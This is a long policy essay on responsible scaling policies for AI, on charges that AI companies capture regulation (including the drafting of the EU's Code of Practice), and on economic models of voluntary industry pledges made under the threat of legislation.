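Mowshowitz said he judged Anthropic's 2023 policy as though he did not trust the company, because the people applying such a policy will be under great pressure, and other companies or governments may copy the text without sharing its drafters' intentions. Read this way, the policy had several weaknesses. For example, if a model failed a test, training would pause while the company analysed the result, but the company could then decide that the test had been too cautious, write a new one and resume training. Mowshowitz called this "takesies-backsies", although he saw why the provision existed, since staff who can never cancel an alarm will try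 not to set it off.

Habryka noticed that the conditions for resuming training were mostly security measures, which Anthropic could put in place whenever it liked. No finding about a model's behaviour would by itself have stopped the company from training a stronger one. Mowshowitz agreed that the promises about training were weak, but thought the promises to withhold dangerous models from users were real.

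Mowshowitz also gave the best evidence against calling Anthropic's policy a publicity exercise. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that he had spent 10 to 20 per cent of his time on it for three months and had written several drafts from scratch, while a co-founder had spent half his working time on it. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its test for autonomous abilities was strict, since a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks was enough to trigger a warning. Mowshowitz called the policy a "costly signal". He was much less impressed by what the other companies sent to the British government for the Bletchley summit. OpenAI's statement had good principles but committed the company to nothing, and Meta would not promise to withhold the weights of a model that proved dangerous. If safety-washing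 means claiming credit for nothing, the accusation fits those documents better than it fits Anthropic's.

Hubinger's defence relied on distinguishing capability tests, which check whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, from safety tests, which check whether it would try. He thought developers could make capability tests reliable by training the model to do its best at the task, which leaves less room for judgement. Nobody yet knew how to build reliable safety tests, and he expected them to require a deep understanding of how models work internally. He therefore wanted RSPs to include an explicit placeholder for safety tests. Once models became capable of taking control from humans, companies would have to fill in that placeholder or stop scaling. He also wanted companies to show that they ran the tests properly, for instance by committing to use an external auditor.

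A reader who replied under *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that people under pressure for results would fill the empty space with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". The reader added that concrete requests are valuable only if they are the right requests.

Karnofsky rejects Mowshowitz's standard altogether. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that a policy strict enough to improve a company where nobody values safety would have to prescribe methods in detail, and he thinks the science is too immature for that. He may be right, but an RSP is then only about as reliable as the people who apply it, and outsiders can't vet them.

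External auditors would answer part of this charge but not all of it, because a company that submits to an auditor voluntarily can also stop. Anthropic could always revise its RSP, as Karnofsky points out, and in February 2026 it replaced the version containing its commitment to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a British research institute. Habryka argued afterwards that a pause had really depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea. Karnofsky replies that he began pushing for the revision a year before it appeared, so the company could hardly have changed its mind on a whim. The difficulty of revising a policy protects its promises for a while, which is the most that any voluntary policy can offer, however well written.

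### A reason for legislators to wait

Campos thinks officials would struggle to tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one, since the difference lies in technical details and neither puts a number on the risk. They would probably choose the weak one because it seems to show that they need not trade progress against safety. Akash, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that even a real improvement could do harm on balance if it entrenched the wrong way of thinking or used up a brief period of political attention on something weak.

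In a 2023 essay, Hubinger expects the opposite, and explains why in more detail than the other defences do. In his scenario, developers promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain levels of ability, and governments see the promises in operation and make them law. By the time models might be able to take control, researchers have learned how to verify that a model is safe, and governments make that verification a legal condition of further scaling. If researchers haven't learned how, companies can't scale further and have to move staff and money from scaling to research on verification.

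He gave several reasons to think the politics would work this way. Success brings influence, so winning early promises, even ones with obvious gaps, makes later ones easier to obtain. Companies and governments are also more willing to give up possible future gains than money they are already making, and the strictest conditions would apply only to future models. Governments also know what to do when 80 per cent of an industry has accepted a safety standard and the rest have not. By contrast, he thought calls for a pause were too vague for officials to act on, although he welcomed the public support they built.

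At the Bletchley summit, Amodei described RSPs as a prototype for regulation and "not intended as a substitute". The philosopher Toby Ord thought this answered much of the criticism, which had treated RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Mowshowitz welcomed the statement too, but wanted Anthropic to say it in the policy itself and everywhere else. He also objected to people who praised RSPs while describing those who asked for more as extreme.

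Another defender replied that Campos had spent almost his whole essay proving something nobody disputed, that RSPs were insufficient. The defender cared more about whether RSPs would make better rules easier to pass, and expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating opportunities to legislate. Campos had briefly addressed this point. The argument that companies will raise their standards over time depends on having enough time, and he asked for an example of any industry that had done so within five years, since aviation had taken decades and repeated crashes.

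Early in 2025, a commenter under Hubinger's essay saw no likely path to 80 per cent of companies having reasonable policies soon, and noted that even Anthropic had not yet written its level 4 requirements. The commenter thought the essay's title was true at best of RSPs that governments enforce. Hubinger replied that government enforcement had always been the second step of his plan. By 2026 he considered it "now extremely unlikely" that RSPs would become regulation, and said people should have less confidence in the original plan.

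Improving the policies does not remove this danger and could make it worse, because a thorough, well-tested voluntary policy gives a reluctant minister a better excuse to wait than a weak one does. The charge therefore applies to any voluntary commitment that works reasonably well.

### What modest requests teach the public

In 2023, campaigners for a halt to AI development accused many in the AI safety community of lying. They wrote that these people privately believed that work on artificial general intelligence should already have stopped and that continuing carried more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, but endorsed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in public much more loudly than they voiced those beliefs. The campaigners called this one of the biggest direct obstacles to their work, because people who hear experts ask for tests and security upgrades will assume that these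 are enough.

The charge of safety-washing is unfair to Karnofsky and Christiano, who both wrote that they wanted more than voluntary commitments. It applies better to people who believed the same but kept quiet. Akash drew this distinction himself, saying he would have been less critical if METR and Anthropic had said as loudly as Karnofsky did that regulation was necessary.

Some of the friendlier language conceded too much, though. METR called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground", and Karnofsky called them a "robustly good compromise". A commenter named aysja objected that a compromise isn't good merely because it lies between two opinions, and that you don't negotiate with someone who wants to kill you about how many limbs he may take.

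The critics offered little evidence that modest requests had persuaded the public that little needed to be done. Mowshowitz wrote in the same analysis that a majority supported calls for a pause or further action. If he was right, most people had not been persuaded, and the more serious worry is about the officials who met the companies and their advisers in person. Anyone who advocates voluntary commitments can adopt Karnofsky's remedy of saying each time that such commitments are not enough.

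### Where the talent and money went

Habryka raised a different objection in February 2026, in the comments under Karnofsky's post. About three years earlier, he wrote, the AI safety community had faced a choice. It could tell policymakers that progress was already too fast and ask for measures to slow it immediately, such as limits on the computing power used for training. Or it could fund evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research to supply the "ifs", and work inside companies and governments to supply the "thens". He said that most of the community's resources went to the second plan, and that no other decision had done more to determine where people in the field worked.

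One commenter thought this overstated the share, and pointed to groups such as Redwood Research that had kept studying how to keep AI systems under control. Habryka put it at roughly 60 per cent of talent and funding. Someone who recruits for METR answered that only two or three of its current staff had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. When another participant listed over a dozen who had been around the field for years, the recruiter disputed most of the names. The two sides were counting different things, and whether METR drew talent away from the field depends partly on whether its staff would otherwise have found other safety work.

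Habryka also claimed that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around its RSP. When told that this didn't sound "remotely right", he conceded that he had overstated it and guessed that the policy accounted for 15 to 20 per cent of the company's work. None of these figures comes from a count of people or grants. The correction makes it less certain that a large amount of effort was diverted, but it doesn't undermine his main complaint, because the 60 per cent figure was about the whole field.

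The same critic of his figures questioned whether the alternative would have gone any better. There had been much less political will to slow AI than RSP supporters hoped, and even less for an immediate pause. Governments had asked companies to report large training runs, but hardly anyone in power had wanted to limit their size. The critic also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake, because it would have sacrificed valuable safety research while barely reducing the risk of catastrophe.

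Habryka replied that he had never proposed a sudden pause in 2023. He wanted to slow progress gradually, with whatever measures were available, until the slowdown amounted to a pause. His examples included taxes on AI chips, legal liability for harm, and moratoriums on new data centres. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 had contained liability rules, and Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress had called for data-centre moratoriums, although Habryka thought many of them were confused about environmental damage. Above all, he wanted people to spend their time telling policymakers directly that AI might cause human extinction. He said almost every policymaker he had seen take the subject seriously concluded that nobody should build superintelligence.

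The other commenter found this comparison unfair because it set one narrow project, RSPs, against nearly everything that might slow AI. The commenter argued that direct attempts to slow AI had achieved less, in both law and company practice, than an equally broad programme of testing models and matching safeguards to the results. Habryka measures success by how much a policy slows the growth of AI capabilities now, and by that measure the whole testing programme scores close to zero. Mowshowitz was similarly severe in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concluding that conditional commitments "do not work" and that a company whose model passes a dangerous-capability test will probably fall back on its own judgement.

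But one commenter who had backed RSPs told Habryka that his view of them had aged better than the commenter's own, while still disagreeing with significant parts of his account. Habryka admitted that he would have been surprised if many useful laws had passed by 2026, because support takes years to build. If that is right, his alternative of direct advocacy is hard to judge by results, because a community that had chosen it in 2023 might have had just as little to show three years later.

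## The charge that companies capture the rules

If safety advocates had put their case directly to policymakers, as Habryka wanted, they would have found the companies' lobbyists already there. The number of people lobbying on AI in the United States more than doubled in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to figures cited by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*

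Wei and colleagues count a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. Lobbying that leads to a good rule is therefore not capture, and neither is a mistake that officials made on their own, even if a company profits from it. Both conditions are hard to establish. When the researchers asked experts what the regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve, they got 14 different goals, so people will disagree about which policies go against the public interest. Showing that influence produced a policy requires knowing what officials would have done without it.

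### How it works without bribery

Capture can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as arising "almost sociologically", through ordinary contact between officials and the companies they oversee, especially in complex technical fields.

Companies can shape rules before anyone drafts them by influencing which problems officials discuss and which solutions seem normal. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. One expert complained to Wei and colleagues that developers keep attention on text and image generation, so that policing and military uses go unexamined. Companies also argue their case in meetings, at hearings and over dinner, and legislators find it awkward to turn lobbyists away because it looks like a snub.

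Developers also know far more about their models than officials do, and can choose what to share. Another expert compared debating technical details with a company to debating strategy with an army that produces all the statistics. Even if the company is honest, the official depends on it for the facts.

People also move between companies and government. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI start-up Mistral, and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Most cases are less blatant. Officials who write the first AI rules know that companies will want to hire people with that experience, and this can affect how they treat those companies even if no one promises them a job. Officials also tend to adopt the views of people they know or admire.

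Companies can also reach officials through academics. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article by seventeen authors that called for more evidence before strict regulation. It found that five of them, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had commercial ties the article didn't disclose.

The strategy of keeping developers engaged deliberately uses several of these channels. Its supporters cultivate good relations with the companies to get information that only the companies have. They hope that company practices will become the model for law, which is agenda-setting with a public purpose. They also benefit when people who care about safety take jobs at the companies, as Karnofsky did. The strategy does not need the crudest forms of influence, such as campaign donations, threats or procedural obstruction, but it depends on the forms that are hardest to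 see.

In the interviews, experts were concerned that announcements such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policy and the White House commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often do good. Basing regulation on a company's template harms the public only if officials would otherwise have adopted something better.

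### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked for any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI.

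Agenda-setting came up as important in 15 interviews and advocacy in 13. Industry influence over academics came up in ten, control of information in nine, and the social or intellectual status of company executives and influence over the media in seven each. Donations and gifts were considered important at the time in only four interviews, and deliberate obstruction of procedure was mentioned in only one.

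Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many were uneasy about how much influence industry had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, but they also feared rules that pursued some public goals at the expense of others.

These counts measure how many informed people considered a channel important, and are only weak evidence of how much effect it had. The researchers picked the experts partly for convenience and gave them a list to choose from. The study is better at explaining how influence works than at measuring it. Interviews suit explanation because most lobbying leaves no public record. Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude from their results that capture has happened or is inevitable.

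### What a hundred news articles found

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in two sets of press articles. The first was a random sample of 25 from 100 articles that the team had collected and discussed while developing its categories. The second set of 75 came from a Google News search covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The search returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by headline keywords and then by relevance, and sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained.

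They sorted what they found into 27 patterns in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They counted 249 instances across the 100 articles. The most common kind was influence over knowledge and debate, which includes hyping products and playing down harms, as well as officials repeating the industry's framing of an issue. Evasion of the law came next, mostly companies ignoring existing laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour or interpreting them in contentious ways.

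The result depends heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the articles from the team's own collection but in 3 per cent of the Reuters articles. People moving between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. Reuters may seldom report lobbying, or the team may have collected striking examples of it, but the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

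The labels also required considerable judgement. Two researchers read each article separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any label that one of them still thought lacked evidence. This is a reasonable method, but another team could easily have arrived at a number quite different from 249.

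The count of 249 also doesn't measure capture as Wei and colleagues define it, because it includes cases where a company broke copyright law or exaggerated what its product can do, even if no policy changed. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it can't establish how these patterns affected regulation. They still want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but their count doesn't provide enough support for that conclusion.

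The study is less informative about safety pledges in particular. About half the articles contained an argument that justified industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape. Arguments for voluntary pledges and codes of conduct over binding rules were among the rarer ones. The articles mostly concern companies resisting law in general, and the legal violations have little to do with dangerous capabilities. Following a single text through its drafts helps show how capture might work on safety rules.

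### Drafting a code with the companies it covers

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, but leaves much of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. A company that signs the Code gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty.

The European Commission appointed thirteen experts to write the Code, who began in September 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers.

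Other organisations outnumbered the AI companies in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the companies had much better access, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl. The experts who chaired the working groups held separate workshops for providers, which about 350 other organisations could not attend. Those organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app, where participants voted for the ones they liked. In meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, and could react only with emojis. Participants told the investigators that they did not receive the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were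 still possible.

The investigators also objected to the consultants who helped the Commission run the process. One of them, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Microsoft, Google and Meta among its paying members. The two investigating groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, according to Euronews. A professor of public management told them that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be politically troubling. The consultants reportedly summarised the written comments that went to the drafters, which gave them some control over what the drafters saw.

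The text changed in ways companies had asked for. The second draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft made it so. On copyright, the second draft required providers to check the legality of datasets they obtained from others, while the third called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing several risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary". Reporters Without Borders left the consultation over the industry's influence in it.

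In an introduction to the third draft published by Digital Watch, the drafters gave a different account. They wrote that they had focused on simplifying and clarifying the Code and adding essential details, and that they would use participants' comments to improve the final version. This explains why the text became shorter, but not why a mandatory risk became optional. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the whole process as a compromise. He told the investigators that the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society, but that the Commission had done so while giving providers direct access.

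Complaints continued after the third draft. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access late in the drafting. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the companies' part in it, saying the Code was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" (quoted by AI Data & Analytics Network). She offered this as a reason for companies to sign, but a critic could cite it as proof of capture.

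This is stronger evidence than either academic study offers, because it matches particular requests to particular changes. It still doesn't establish that the provider workshops caused those changes. The Commission had already committed to cutting regulation, and the American government was pressing it to soften the Code, so officials might have removed the same clauses without the workshops.

The investigation does show why the companies had leverage. One civil society participant said that the Code would be "a joke" if providers didn't sign it, so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign". The participant was describing the strategy of keeping developers engaged. Civil society groups also had to choose whether to take part, but with much less leverage. Staying lent the process their approval, but they expected the minimum requirements to fall further if they left.

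### The theory that large developers want strict rules

In debates about AI, people who talk about regulatory capture often have nearly the opposite worry, that large developers want licences and expensive safety tests because they can afford them and smaller rivals can't. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of regulatory capture in 1971, as arguing that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some who accuse AI developers of capture, including Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has also promised money to political candidates who oppose what it considers misguided regulation.

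The two theories predict different behaviour. A large developer that wants to shut out rivals would ask for binding law, because a voluntary code doesn't bind a rival who refuses to sign, and would oppose exemptions for small companies. A developer that wants light rules would prefer voluntary codes, try to reduce the number of models covered, and privately resist some of what it supports in public.

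Most of the behaviour described here fits the second prediction. Google and Microsoft asked the drafters of the EU Code for fewer obligations. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Raising that threshold frees the models just below it, so a company trying to burden smaller competitors would be unlikely to ask for it. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

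Only three of the 17 experts interviewed talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that training runs costing a billion dollars already keep newcomers out. The other thought that developers' AI businesses were still too small to need protecting, a reason that weakens as their revenue grows.

A former congressional staffer suggested a motive that combines the two theories. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because its own costs would barely rise while competitors would have to catch up. Such a company would support regulation up to its current practice and oppose anything stricter. Supporters of responsible scaling policies hoped these policies would become law, but a developer's endorsement of a law based on its own policy is weak evidence that it would accept a stricter one.

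The two theories also call for different responses. If companies mainly want weak rules, their agreement to a proposal is a reason to check whether it requires too little. If they want to exclude rivals, a strict rule may harm competition but still reduce risk. Scott Alexander was willing to accept that trade-off, provided the large companies had to slow down too.

### Using what companies know

The best reply to the charge of capture is that officials can't write workable technical rules without the companies. A rule doesn't protect anyone if it requires a test that nobody knows how to run. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because regulators need the industry's expertise and need to see what it is doing. Companies may also want well-designed rules, since bad ones cost them money too.

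But people with expertise also tend to have a stake in the rules. A former congressional staffer described a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime. They gave Congress a mix of useful knowledge and points that suited their employer. The staffer also thought that congressional offices are less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation when they have more technical experts, some of whom industry pays for. That may be because the experts steer the offices away from bad ideas, or because they bring the industry's assumptions with them.

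The EU Code provides another example. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that some provisions would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit. Karnofsky made much the same argument while at Anthropic, warning that low-value requirements divert safety staff from better work. The argument may be correct in both cases, but an official with no engineers of her own can't check it and will probably have to judge it by how much she trusts the person making it.

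For this reason Wei and colleagues put most weight on building technical expertise in government and civil society with funding from outside the industry. Regulators could also rely less on what companies volunteer by requiring them to report information and then verifying it. Groups outside the industry should get access before there is a draft, because the first text determines much of what follows. The researchers suggest enforcing ethics rules more strictly for officials who leave for industry jobs, but warn that governments also need people who know the industry.

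Birhane and colleagues draw on experience with tobacco and other industries, and cite proposals for binding rules on contact between government and industry, separation of public and private interests, and independent audits. They think procedural safeguards are hard to introduce once an industry has a strong hold on government, and that public campaigns and organised labour may have to apply pressure first.

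Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews doubted that transparency would be enough, and many thought no targeted measure could address influence through shared networks and status. This is a difficulty for the strategy of keeping developers engaged, which depends on good personal relations. Some precautions take little effort, though. The Commission could have published the minutes of its provider workshops and held a civil society workshop before the second draft. Neither step would have denied the drafters any of the companies' knowledge.

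The companies' leverage came mainly from their ability to refuse to sign, which better procedure would not have removed. The AI Act limits that leverage because a company that rejects the Code must still comply with the law and prove it another way. The harder that alternative is, the less the drafters have to concede to get companies to sign.

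## What decides how much a company will accept

Economists who study pollution have modeled, in general terms, the kind of leverage that companies had over the EU's Code. In their models, the most a company will agree to depends on what it expects to happen if it refuses. What developers will accept therefore changes with politics, and a voluntary agreement can itself change it.

These economists pay most attention to the legislative threat, which is how likely companies think binding rules are if they do not act themselves.

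### Deals made under threat

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) modeled a regulator who offers a polluter an agreement to cut its emissions. If the two cannot agree, a law may pass. With a single polluter, some agreement always exists that leaves both sides better off, and the cut is generally larger when the law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the cut may reach the level that is best for society. Later models build on their subsequent journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998).

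Segerson and Miceli found that free-riding can make an agreement less likely when there are several polluters. If an agreement prevents legislation, every company benefits, including those that didn't sign, so each would rather leave the effort to the others.

Companies can also act before anyone offers them a deal. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) argues that political action is costly to the public because people have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. They will do so only if they expect the gain to exceed the cost. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to the public and organising for it would cost 20. If companies voluntarily provide a little more than 30, the law would add less than 20, so people have no reason to organise. The public is no worse off, since a successful campaign would also have left it with 30 after costs.

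But if organising costs 45, companies need to offer only a little over 5. Companies can offer less to keep people from organising when an issue is harder to follow. This could matter for AI, where voters can hardly judge whether a laboratory has secured its model weights.

Maxwell and colleagues also tested the idea on toxic chemical releases. They used membership in conservation groups as a stand-in for the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their releases more when the threat grew. The stand-in is imperfect, because rising environmental concern could also influence companies through their customers and employees.

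### What a pledge is worth to each side

The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from any of these papers. Suppose a law would cost a developer 100 and give the public protection worth 100. The law has a 60 per cent chance of passing if the developer makes no pledge and a 30 per cent chance if it makes one. If the law passes, it replaces the pledge.

The developer expects to pay 60 without a pledge. If it signs one, it expects to pay 30 for the law plus 70 per cent of the pledge's cost, because it bears that cost only if no law passes. It will therefore sign if the pledge costs at most 30 divided by 0.7, or about 43. The general limit is (p0 − p1)C/(1 − p1), where p0 is the chance of a law without the pledge, p1 is the chance with it, and C is the law's cost.

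The same calculation applies to the public. It expects protection worth 60 without a pledge, so it gains only if the pledge provides more than (p0 − p1)B/(1 − p1), where B is the protection the law would give. This threshold is also about 43. A pledge that costs the developer 30 and provides protection worth 30 leaves the developer 9 better off and the public 9 worse off. Both gain only if the pledge provides more protection per unit of cost than the law would.

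A pledge can do this if it starts with the cheapest safeguards. If costs rise with the square of the protection, for instance, half the law's protection costs a quarter as much. Any pledge that provides between about 43 and 65 units then benefits both sides. This supports Karnofsky's principle of seeking the most safety per unit of "business pain", but a pledge must also provide a minimum amount of protection. A very cheap pledge can score well by his measure and still leave the public worse off, because the public loses more protection from the lost legislation than the pledge provides.

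The table shows how the developer's limit changes when the law would still cost it 100.

| Chance of a law without the pledge | Chance of a law with the pledge | Most the developer will pay for the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 60 |
| 60% | 30% | 43 |
| 60% | 50% | 20 |
| 20% | 10% | 11 |
| 60% | 70% | It will not sign |

The developer gains most from an agreement that rules out the law altogether, as in the first row. When a law was never likely, as in the fourth row, the developer offers very little, and an advocate who asks what it will accept learns mainly that the legislature is weak.

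People who campaign for legislation can therefore help those who negotiate with companies, even if the two groups dislike each other. If a campaign raises the chance of a law to 80 per cent when there is no pledge, and a pledge still lowers it to 30 per cent, the developer will accept a pledge costing up to 71. A costlier law also raises this limit, and doubling C doubles it. But companies fight harder against stricter laws, so a very ambitious bill may be less likely to pass, which would offset some of the effect of its higher cost.

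The example also shows why a company's willingness to sign is ambiguous. A company that cares only about costs and still accepts an expensive pledge must expect the pledge to make a law much less likely. For the public, that lower chance of a law counts against whatever the pledge provides.

### Whether a pledge weakens the threat

The drop from 60 to 30 per cent is an assumption, but experiments give some reason to expect a drop. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* (2018) tested how three groups of people reacted to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three less inclined to seek strict government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined. A summit at which all the leading developers sign the same text may therefore reduce demand for a law more than a single company's policy does. However, people's responses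 in an experiment may not predict how a legislature would vote.

*Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) describes how this could happen inside government. In the model, a company first cleans up on its own. The regulator then tries to negotiate an agreement and turns to the legislature only if that fails. Getting a law passed takes effort, because someone has to collect evidence, answer objections and put other business aside. The regulator adds effort until any more would not be worth the additional gain. If the company has already provided half of what the law would achieve, the law can add only the other half, so the regulator pushes less hard for it.

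A company can weaken the threat of legislation by doing some of the work before bargaining starts. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude that this self-regulation makes society worse off if a negotiated agreement follows it, and better off if the regulator can only legislate. The Seoul commitments fit the first case, since some developers already had their own frameworks. By this reasoning, governments may have started from a weaker position than they would have had a year earlier.

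The conclusion depends on how the model is set up, though. Fleckinger and Glachant report that an earlier model, in which the government tries to legislate before offering a voluntary programme, gave the opposite result. In a variant of their own model, where the regulator influences how strict the law is but not its chance of passing, self-regulation does neither good nor harm.

All this assumes that companies keep the agreement. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption, since regulators usually have no legal means of enforcing such agreements. The only penalty for breaking one is then a later law, so the company compares the cost of complying now with the discounted cost of the law, including what it would spend on lobbying. Suppose the law would cost 100 and lobbying 10, and the company gives costs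 that far in the future half their weight. It will then keep a promise that costs up to 55, half of the combined 110. It may also sign a stricter agreement that it doesn't intend to keep, because signing postpones the law.

A frontier developer probably discounts the future heavily. If it thinks the next two years will decide who leads the industry, a law that takes three years to pass does not worry it much. Glachant's journal article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, concludes that unenforceable agreements can do better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily. AI companies may well lobby that effectively, but the condition about discounting is hard to meet in a race.

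### Why sign something that makes a law more likely?

In the table's last row, the pledge raises the chance of a law from 60 to 70 per cent. A developer that cares only about its costs would refuse such a pledge even if it were free. Christiano and Hubinger hoped that responsible scaling policies would have this effect. If they were right, companies that signed knowing this must have had some motive besides cost. If the pledge costs 20, its other benefits would have to be worth at least 16 to the company, with 10 to offset the likelier law and 6 to offset the pledge's expected cost.

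Reputation is an obvious candidate, since a company can gain from a good one whether or not a law follows. In research on voluntary pollution control, the people a company wants to impress include customers, investors and employees who care about the environment. For frontier developers, employees may matter most, because capable researchers are scarce and some of them worry about the technology they are building. Karnofsky thought that responsible scaling policies worked mostly through such people. But a company seeking a good reputation has more reason to publish an impressive document than to do the careful work behind it, because the document is easier to see.

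Customer demand is probably a weaker motive. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't leak their data, but they have little reason to pay extra for protection against a weapon that someone else might build. In *Green firms bearing gifts* (Regulation, 2003), the economist Thomas Lyon, who co-wrote *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, judged that green marketing and cost savings played only modest roles in companies' environmental efforts. He described a project in which an environmental group helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at a Michigan plant by 37 per cent and save $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to do something similar, and none accepted.

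Legal protection and lighter treatment by officials are more concrete benefits. After an accident, a company that followed an industry standard can cite that as evidence that it wasn't negligent. Innes and Sam (2008) describe a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. Companies that sign the EU's Code get a similar benefit. Neither legal protection nor lighter treatment gives a company much reason to do more than the standard requires.

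A company may also want a law because the law would hurt its rivals more than itself. DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and its margins were low. It was also ahead in developing substitutes. In 1988, a year after governments had agreed to halve production by 1999, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether by that date. By June 1990, governments had agreed to a complete phase-out. Lyon thinks DuPont's promise influenced them because it showed that the goal was affordable, and because a company's conduct is more convincing than its lobbying.

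DuPont's case is the best historical model for the hope that voluntary practice leads to law, and it depended on DuPont expecting to profit from the law. A developer with unusually good security could be in the same position. But the evidence so far shows AI companies mostly seeking lighter rules, so few of them seem to expect to profit from stricter ones. Governments can create the motive by promising to reward early action once a law exists. Lyon saw this in American climate policy in the early 2000s, where promised credits for early emission cuts had value only if mandatory limits followed, which gave companies a reason to want those limits.

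A company that expects a law anyway may sign a pledge to influence what the law requires. Suppose the pledge raises the chance of a law to 70 per cent, but the law will copy the company's existing practice and cost it only 50. The company then expects to pay 35 for the law and will accept a pledge costing up to about 83, even though signing makes legislation more likely. But if the weaker law also gives half the protection, the public gains only if the pledge provides more than 83 in protection.

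Finally, some of the people who run these companies may be worried about the harm their models could do. A chief executive who believes his models could help kill millions of people has a reason to accept costs that no other motive would justify. He may even want a law, for both selfless and commercial reasons, because it would let him add safeguards without losing ground to competitors. Concern varies between companies, so an advocate who relies on it will get the most from those that need the least pressure. It can also fall when leaders change or money runs short.

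### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry is a test case for how companies behave when they make promises under public pressure and nobody can punish them for falling short. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made most of the industry's output, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Lyon quotes a former president of the association who called the programme "the industry's franchise to operate".

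Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce waste and releases, for example, but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and submitted a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its method as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000, the association had not expelled any member for poor performance.

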